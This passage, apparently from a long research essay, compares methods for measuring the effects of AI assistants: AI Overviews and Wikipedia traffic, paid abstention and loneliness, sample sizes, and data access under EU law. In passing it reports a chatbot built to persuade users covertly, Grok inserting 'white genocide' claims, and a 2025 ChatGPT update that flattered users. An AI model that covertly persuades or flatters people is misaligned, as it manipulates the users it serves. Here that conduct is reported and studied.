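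These firms track lists of search terms, which may not resemble what people type. More importantly, $e$ depends on the searches that lead people to Wikipedia, and those are more likely than most to show an overview. According to Search Engine Land, 88 percent of the search terms that produced an overview in March 2025 were requests for information, compared with 71 percent of all searches in Agarwal and Sen's sample. If 18 percent of all searches show an overview, these figures imply a rate of about 22 percent for informational searches ($0.18 \times 0.88 / 0.71$). The rate also varied greatly by subject and month. For education searches it halved to 13 percent in June 2024, and Search Engine Land's *Google AI Overviews volatility continues* reports that it reached 38 percent in July. According to *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Google doesn't publish its rules for when an overview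 appears.

Counting only Americans is also a mistake, because Britain and India, which together account for about a fifth of English Wikipedia's page views, got overviews in August 2024. More than 100 countries had them by the end of October. If every other country got them in October, about 62 percent of the visits between May and December came from places that already had overviews. This is an upper limit, because some countries still didn't have them at the end of the year.

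The table shows how much these choices matter. The last column shows the reverse calculation, which predicts the fall in visits to Wikipedia from the experiment's 39.8 percent.

| Countries counted | Searches with an overview | Share of visits affected ($e$) | Implied fall where an overview appeared | Overall fall that the experiment predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7% | 2.5% | 216% (impossible) | 1.0% |
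| United States | 18% | 6.5% | 84% | 2.6% |
| All, from their launch dates | 18% | 10.1% | 54% | 4.0% |
| All, from their launch dates | 22% | 12.3% | 44% | 4.9% |

With the inputs in the last row, the experiment predicts almost exactly what Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan found. The two studies are therefore compatible, but their agreement is weak evidence for either, because other defensible inputs give predictions as low as 1 percent.

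The studies may also differ for reasons unrelated to exposure. The experiment covers clicks to all websites, and hiding the overviews mainly increased clicks on the links at the top of the page. People clicked on the first link about half as often when an overview appeared above the search links as when the extension hid the overview. Wikipedia is often near the top, so it may lose more clicks than the average site. The experiment also took place more than a year later and only on desktop computers, whereas many people read Wikipedia on phones.

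Unequal trends are another possible reason. If visits to English articles had fallen by 1 percentage point more than visits to German ones even without overviews, the implied effect would be too large by 15 points in the table's second row and by 8 in its last.

Rescaling can at least show when an estimate is too large to be true. The comparison with Japanese articles used only months when overviews were limited to the United States, and it gave a fall of 16.53 percent. Even if every overview had prevented a visit, a fall that large would require overviews on 46 percent of the American Google searches that would otherwise have led to Wikipedia. That seems too many for mid-2024, so the estimate probably includes a difference in trends.

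### Two weeks without any assistant

Natural and randomised experiments can't yet be compared on loneliness, because nobody has measured it during a ban or an outage. The only evidence on losing an assistant comes from an experiment by Zhao and colleagues, who paid ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants. They assigned 306 people to stop for two weeks and 319 to stop for one day, and used a browser extension to block 36 AI sites.

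Compared with the one-day group, people in the two-week group became less lonely, by 0.10 standard deviations (p = 0.03), and met people in person more often, by 0.18 standard deviations. Their general mood and working hours didn't change significantly. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked relatives or colleagues questions they would normally have asked a chatbot.

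These effects are small, and the two groups dropped out at different rates. About 86 percent of the two-week group completed the final survey, compared with 74 percent of the one-day group, who had $5.71 at stake instead of $80. For dropout to explain the whole effect, the extra people missing from the one-day group would need to have become about 0.7 standard deviations less lonely than those who stayed. That is unlikely, but a difference of about 0.1 would be enough to make the result statistically insignificant.

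Participants also knew what they had given up and may have expected to feel better. Having the comparison group stop for a day reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Two weeks after the experiment, the group that stopped for two weeks was still 0.16 standard deviations less lonely than the comparison group. But among people who shared their records, ChatGPT use no longer differed significantly between the groups. The experience may have changed people's habits or how they answered questions about loneliness.

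Bans and outages measure something different:

| | Paid abstention | Italy's ban | Outages |
|---|---|---|---|
| What people lost | All the main assistants | ChatGPT | Usually ChatGPT alone |
| For how long | Two weeks | Four weeks | Usually hours |
| Did they agree to it? | Yes | No | No |
| Did they know when it would end? | Yes | No | No |
| Who else lost it? | Almost nobody they knew | Everyone in the country | Users in most countries |
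| Main outcomes | Loneliness, time with people | Code, analysts' forecasts | Share trading |

The fourth row could change the size of the effect, and the fifth could change even its direction. If only one person gives up ChatGPT, they can ask a colleague who still has it and has time to help. If the whole office loses it, everyone has more reason to talk to one another but may also be busier. The gap between the groups in daily social contacts also grew over the two weeks, so a two-hour outage would probably miss most of it.

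The unchanged working time is also consistent with the estimate that Italian programmers produced 6.4 percent less during the ban, because people can work the same hours and finish less.

The two methods have produced similar numbers for Facebook. When Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Americans to stay off the site for four weeks in 2018, well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. The study of Facebook's arrival on American campuses found that it worsened mental health by 0.085 standard deviations. The similarity may be partly luck, because the campus figure includes students' effects on one another and comes from a much simpler version of the site.

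### Has anyone measured the effect on votes?

Two randomised designs can also give different results. Velez and colleagues tested two on the same issue, using a chatbot that argued against people's views on a universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone. When the chatbot argued covertly during eight weeks of ordinary use, support for a payment of $1,500 a month moved 1 percentage point in the intended direction (95 percent confidence interval, −1.6 to 3.7). A single openly persuasive conversation moved it 21 points (17 to 25).

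Some people assigned to the covert chatbot never heard its arguments, but this explains only part of the gap. Assignment to the covert chatbot raised the share of people who heard at least one argument by 51 percentage points. Dividing the average effect on a three-question scale by 0.51 gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations for those who heard an argument because of this assignment, which is still about a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. The covert chatbot also said less about the subject, with a median of 54 words in each conversation where it came up, compared with 212 in the open one. And people answered the questions immediately after the open conversation, when its effect was probably strongest.

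The covert result is the better guide to what a natural experiment might find, because people chose what to talk about. But the chatbot, unlike most assistants, was instructed to persuade.

No natural experiment seems to have credibly measured how assistants affect political opinions or votes. The closest is the study of Reddit's political forum before and after ChatGPT's release, but regression to the mean could explain its result on polarisation, and comments are a poor substitute for votes. A sudden change in a chatbot's politics would make a more promising natural experiment. Velez and colleagues note that in May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into unrelated conversations. But the episode was brief, and so blatant that many users could see something was wrong.

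Any effect on votes would also be hard to detect. Suppose a free offer raised assistant use by 10 percentage points in some towns, and new users' votes shifted by 1 point, the effect found for the covert chatbot. Election results in those towns would then differ from results elsewhere by 0.1 points, a quarter of the smallest Fox News estimate. The true difference could be even smaller, because people seldom discuss elections with assistants. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for the last week of September 2026, when about 0.5 percent of Americans' conversations with its assistant, Claude, involved elections or voting and about 0.01 percent were requests for advice on how to vote.

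### What each method misses

Randomised experiments are better at isolating one change. Agarwal and Sen knew which searches would have shown an overview and who saw it, so they didn't need to guess the exposure or assume parallel trends. But their participants may not be typical of Google users. Of the 3,710 people who began the screening survey, 1,065 entered the analysis. The rest were ineligible, dropped out, failed checks on their browsing history or, in a few cases, had unreliable data. People who let researchers' software record their browsing may also use Google differently from those who refuse.

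Researchers can avoid this if a company runs the experiment on its own users. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) describes how *The Washington Post* did so in the autumn of 2024. Without recruiting anyone, the newspaper assigned 37,561 readers who searched its website to see ordinary results either alone or with an AI answer above them. The two groups still differed slightly in what they had done before they searched.

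Randomised groups also remain comparable only while people stay in them. The extension sent Agarwal and Sen's third group to AI Mode, and many people in that group removed the extension or installed another one to get round it. Those who remained clicked through to other websites 0.36 times per search, compared with 0.52 for people with ordinary overviews. AI Mode may have caused the difference, or the people who like visiting websites may have left.

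Awareness of being studied is a serious problem in experiments that pay people to give up AI and then ask how lonely they feel, but it hardly matters in experiments where people don't notice that their AI overviews are missing.

Natural experiments can cover whole populations for months or years, including people who would never join a study. The Wikipedia estimates include readers on phones and people who refuse browser extensions. They could also include effects that build up slowly, such as readers learning to trust overviews and ceasing to look for Wikipedia's link. An experiment that hides overviews for two weeks can't undo habits formed over the previous year and a half.

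The randomised experiment is better for measuring how one overview affects one search, while a natural experiment with a sound comparison group is better for measuring how much traffic a website loses over a year. Neither can replace the other without a reliable record of how often overviews appeared, which only Google has for the searches that lead to Wikipedia.

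## What data and how many people would a convincing study need?

Researchers usually hear about a change to an assistant after it has happened, so they have to look for a comparison group among people who didn't get it. They would get stronger evidence by planning a study before the change. Suppose a company is about to add a daily news summary to a widely used assistant, and researchers want to know whether the summaries shift public opinion.

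### A plan published before the launch

The company divides a country into 200 regions and randomly picks 100 to get the summaries in September. The other 100 get them in December. The researchers choose a question that splits the public evenly, such as whether to build more nuclear power stations, and publish their plan in August.

| Decision | Choice |
|---|---|
| Estimand | Effect of three months' access on the share of all adults who favour new nuclear power stations |
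| Source of variation | The lottery |
| Comparison group | The 100 regions that wait until December |
| Outcome data | A survey of the same people in August and late November, whether or not they use the assistant |
| Measure of use | The company's count of people who read the summaries, by region |
| Checks | Equal support in both groups in August; no effect on a question that the summaries never cover; a similar result without regions that border the other group |

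Nobody in the waiting regions has the summaries, so the first stage is the share of adults in the early regions who read them. The researchers should also read a few hundred test summaries and state which way they expect opinion to move, because opposite effects could cancel each other out.

Publishing the plan matters because reasonable choices of method can give very different answers, as they did in the two estimates of Wikipedia's lost readers. People who have already seen the results can't easily choose between methods impartially.

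Real launches are seldom this easy to study. AI Overviews reached France on 22 July 2026, according to *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews* (Rijo, 2026), and French publishers have already sent evidence from the launch to an EU investigation. But France is a single treated country, and the launch came at the start of the summer holidays. Google had already launched the feature in Germany, Italy and Spain in March 2025, so those countries would not be an untreated comparison group.

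### Why the sample runs to millions

Suppose 10 percent of adults in the early regions read the summaries, and reading them raises support by 1 percentage point, about as much as the covert chatbot moved opinion in eight weeks. Average support in the early regions would then rise by only 0.1 percentage points.

Let $p$ be the share of people who favour new power stations and $n$ the number surveyed in each group. The standard error of the difference between the groups is $\sqrt{2p(1-p)/n}$. Researchers usually want an 80 percent chance of detecting a real effect at the 5 percent significance level, which requires the effect $d$ to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance test and 0.84 for the 80 percent). Solving for $n$ gives

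$$
n = \frac{2 \times 2.8^2 \times p(1-p)}{d^2} \approx \frac{16\,p(1-p)}{d^2} = \frac{16 \times 0.5 \times 0.5}{0.001^2} = 4{,}000{,}000
$$

The study therefore needs about 4 million people in each group. The formula squares $d$, which is the first stage multiplied by the effect on users, so halving the share of people who use a feature quadruples the required sample.

| Rise in use | People per group, if the effect on users is 1 point | People per group, if it is 5 points |
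|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 4,000,000 | 160,000 |
| 25 points | 640,000 | 25,600 |
| 50 points | 160,000 | 6,400 |
| 100 points | 40,000 | 1,600 |

Asking the same people in August and November reduces the sample needed, because most of the variation in November's answers was already there in August. If the two answers have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the August answer leaves 36 percent of the variance, and the required sample falls to 1.44 million people per group. Even at $1 an answer, surveying both groups twice would cost nearly $6 million.

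The formula also treats everyone as an independent observation, although people in the same region share local news. Suppose that by November, support in a typical region would have drifted half a point from the national trend even without the summaries. With $m$ people surveyed in each region, the required sample grows by the design effect:

$$
\text{design effect} = 1 + (m-1)\rho
$$

where $\rho$ is the share of the variation in answers that lies between regions. Here $\rho$ is $0.005^2/0.25 = 0.0001$, which looks negligible. But 4 million people in 100 regions means 40,000 in each, so the design effect is about 5. The simple survey would then need 20 million people per group, in 500 regions instead of 100. The EU's statistical office divides the whole Union into fewer than 1,200 small regions, so the study would need most of them.

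Surveying more people in the original 200 regions wouldn't solve this. Even if every adult answered, the smallest effect the study could reliably detect would be

$$
2.8 \times 0.5 \times \sqrt{2/100} \approx 0.2 \text{ points}
$$

or 2 points among readers. A habit that someone already records, such as visits to news sites, would save the cost of a survey, but it would still drift from region to region.

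### What a null result can rule out

Most researchers will have to work with far fewer people. The table shows the 95 percent confidence interval if the estimated effect were exactly zero in a study with 100 regions in each group. The interval allows for the half-point of regional drift but not for the August survey.

| People per group | Effect of access | Effect on readers |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | ±2.0 points | ±20 points |
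| 20,000 | ±1.0 | ±10 |
| 100,000 | ±0.46 | ±4.6 |
| 4,000,000 | ±0.15 | ±1.5 |

A study with 20,000 people per group could rule out a shift as large as the 21 points that followed one openly persuasive conversation. It couldn't rule out a shift of 5 points, let alone 1, so finding no shift wouldn't show that news summaries don't change opinions. Even a shift of 0.1 points can matter. In Florida in 2000, it would have been about 6,000 votes, more than ten times George W. Bush's margin.

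Regional drift barely affects the smaller studies, because their sampling noise is much larger. A researcher with money for 20,000 interviews per group should therefore focus more on finding a change that many people will use than on adding regions.

*AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) overinterprets a null result. The paper tests whether AI use in countries whose main language has little online text was catching up with use elsewhere between 2024 and 2025. The estimated change in the gap was 0.08 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −1.21 to 2.00. The paper concludes that these countries are not catching up. But only about 10 percent of working-age people there used AI, so the interval is consistent with substantial catching up and with falling further behind.

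### Who saw what, and when

These calculations assume that the researchers know which people had the summaries. Outsiders often have to infer this from news reports, and the company may have started with a few users in every region. If a share $q$ of people in each group are misclassified, the observed difference shrinks by a factor of $1-2q$ and the required sample grows by a factor of $1/(1-2q)^2$. With a fifth of people misclassified, a study that needed 4 million people per group would need 11 million.

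Asking people what they saw is also unreliable, since hardly anyone noticed when Agarwal and Sen's browser extension hid AI Overviews. If half of the readers in our example didn't recall the summaries, the first stage measured by a survey would be 5 points instead of 10, and the estimated effect on readers would be twice the true effect.

| Source | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
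| Surveys | Opinions, and the use people remember | Use that people forget or never noticed |
| Browsing panels | Sites visited and time spent | Often phones; people who refuse tracking |
| App data | Downloads and time in the app | Use in a browser; what the assistant wrote |
| Public traces, such as posts and code | What very large numbers of people did | Which of them used an assistant |
| The company's logs | Version, date and text for each account | Opinions, and whatever people do elsewhere |

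A convincing study has to combine the last row with one of the others. It may not need to link them person by person, because the lottery assigned whole regions. The company could supply the number of readers in each region, and the researchers could supply the opinion data.

### What the companies publish

OpenAI publishes usage figures through a project called Signals. *Signals individual data* (2026) covers a sample of messages from July 2024 to September 2026, from account types that individuals usually manage. In October 2026 the company added figures on 165 work activities in nearly 100 countries and, in *ChatGPT's expanding world of work* (2026), invited researchers to match them with other economic data. Some figures are also available below the national level. *How India uses ChatGPT* (2026) ranks Telangana first and Karnataka second among Indian states for use of OpenAI's coding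 tools.

These figures would help a researcher choose where to run a study, but they are much less useful for estimating an effect. OpenAI publishes them after a delay and only as aggregates, so researchers can't follow a person from one version of ChatGPT to the next. It also protects them with differential privacy, which adds random noise so that nobody can tell whether a particular person is in the data. The Indian series are monthly, so a change as brief as the flattering update of April 2025 would barely show in the average.

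Anthropic's Economic Index sorts samples of conversations with Claude by the kind of work involved and, since September 2025, also by country and US state. The releases come months apart and cover only Claude's users, who may have switched from another assistant. Microsoft's AI User Share, which Misra and colleagues used, estimates the share of working-age people who use AI in 147 countries. This measure is closer to what a first stage needs because it counts people rather than messages, but their study could compare only two dates.

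Company researchers can work with much richer data. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (Daepp and Slaughter, 2026) uses Microsoft's records of 686,722 conversations by 54,841 users of its Copilot chatbot. Only the two researchers had access to the conversations, and they deleted them after classifying them. This protected users, but it means nobody else can reanalyse the conversations around the date of a change in Copilot. The researchers also left out anyone with fewer than five conversations, which is sensible for describing regular users but would bias a study of a change that drove people away.

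### What European law opens up

The European Union's Digital Services Act may give outsiders access to such records. Its rules on researchers' access to data apply only to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to this group as a search engine, and OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the extra duties (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). No other standalone chatbot appears to be on the list, which last changed that August (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*). Google Search, where AI Overviews appear, was already covered.

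ChatGPT's DSA designation may not cover everything people do with it. In *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out that the designation is based on the search function's 159.1 million EU users, who are only part of the total. They argue that ordinary chat could count as a "related system", but the Commission hasn't decided. The designation would probably cover news summaries that draw on web searches, but access to a year of someone's conversations about their marriage is much less certain.

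Article 40 of the Act lets researchers get data that is already public on a service, or apply as "vetted researchers" for data that isn't. Vetted researchers could get what a causal study needs. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 1.7.2025* (2025) lists, as data they could request, individual histories of what people saw and the results of A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions to randomly chosen users. Tech Policy Press' *Data Sharing and the Delegated Act of Europe’s DSA* notes that platforms usually use such tests to decide whether to launch a feature, so they may already have run many relevant experiments.

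Vetted researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. According to the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025), the research must also concern "systemic risks", which include harm to elections, public debate and mental well-being. A study of news summaries and political opinion would easily meet this requirement, but a study of whether ChatGPT helps people write reports faster probably wouldn't.

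Regulators had received 49 applications through the second route by 19 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026). They had approved none by mid-September, according to a talk by the social scientist Katrin Weller that Bruns (2026) reports in *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act in Search Engine Research*. One of the first requests came from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, which asked how many people still visit websites after a Google search instead of just reading the AI Overview. Vermeulen and Lemoine write that the group is already using its access, which is hard to reconcile with Weller's account.

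Applications are also slow. DSA Observatory's *If at first you don't succeed* (2026) describes a team that asked for TikTok data on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, refused on 19 February 2026 because the application failed five of seven conditions. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* explains that it handles services established in Ireland, and OpenAI's European company is there. The regulator has 80 working days to respond, so researchers who apply for ChatGPT data in January 2027 may wait until about May for a first answer. The law also covers only data that a company already holds, so it can't be used to make a company assign users at random.

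### What a company could do cheaply

The simplest step is to publish the date and regional order of every release, including partial ones. Without that information, Corpus and colleagues had to leave out six months of Change.org petitions. Weekly counts of how many people in each region had a new feature and how many used it would also have let them estimate how much access increased use (the first stage).

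A company that releases features in stages anyway could choose the order at random, which medical researchers call a stepped-wedge trial. If 10 of 20 regions go first, there are 184,756 possible ways to choose them, and researchers can check how unusual the actual result is among all of these. With four countries and one latecomer, as on Change.org, there are only four ways to choose the latecomer.

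A company could also keep a small random group of users, called a holdout group, on the old version for a few months. If everyone else gets a new model, the share of people using it differs between the groups by almost 100 percentage points, so 40,000 survey answers per group are enough to detect a 1-point shift. With one person in ten responding, the company would have to keep 400,000 people on the old version, which is a quarter of one percent of ChatGPT's search users in the EU. It would need to send the survey by email, since people who dislike the new version may have stopped opening the app.

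Rolling out an assistant to regions in random order captures spillovers within each region, which a holdout doesn't. But it needs a much larger sample.

### Objections from companies and users

Regional counts pose little privacy risk. Nobody can identify a person from a count of 41,300 people in a region who read a summary, and adding random noise of up to a hundred people either way for extra protection would hardly affect the estimate. Linking a person's conversations to their survey answers is far more intrusive. Researchers should ask participants for permission first, and analyse the linked data on a secure system that prevents copying.

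Consent is a harder problem for the experiments themselves. In 2014 Facebook researchers reported that they had altered the emotional tone of 689,003 people's news feeds without asking them, and many people were outraged. Companies can reply that they already test new versions on users, as OpenAI did with the flattering update, and that drawing lots changes only who gets a planned release first. This is a good defence of random order, but it doesn't justify building a more persuasive assistant to see whether it works, which would need explicit consent and an independent ethics review.

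Commercial secrecy can justify delaying the release of regional figures, which would show competitors where a product is doing well, but not withholding release dates, which users notice within hours. Under the EU rules, commercial concerns may change how researchers access the data but aren't grounds for automatic refusal. A company may be more worried that a study will find something embarrassing, and access rules won't make it volunteer for such a study.

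The strongest objection is that a holdout could keep people on a more dangerous version. If a new model is better at responding to someone who is suicidal, no sample size justifies withholding it. Companies should exempt urgent safety fixes and end a holdout early if evidence of harm appears. But they often don't know in advance which version is safer. In April 2025, for example, the new version flattered people, and a holdout group would have been spared it. Exempting urgent safety fixes would also leave researchers with no randomised evidence on whether those fixes worked.
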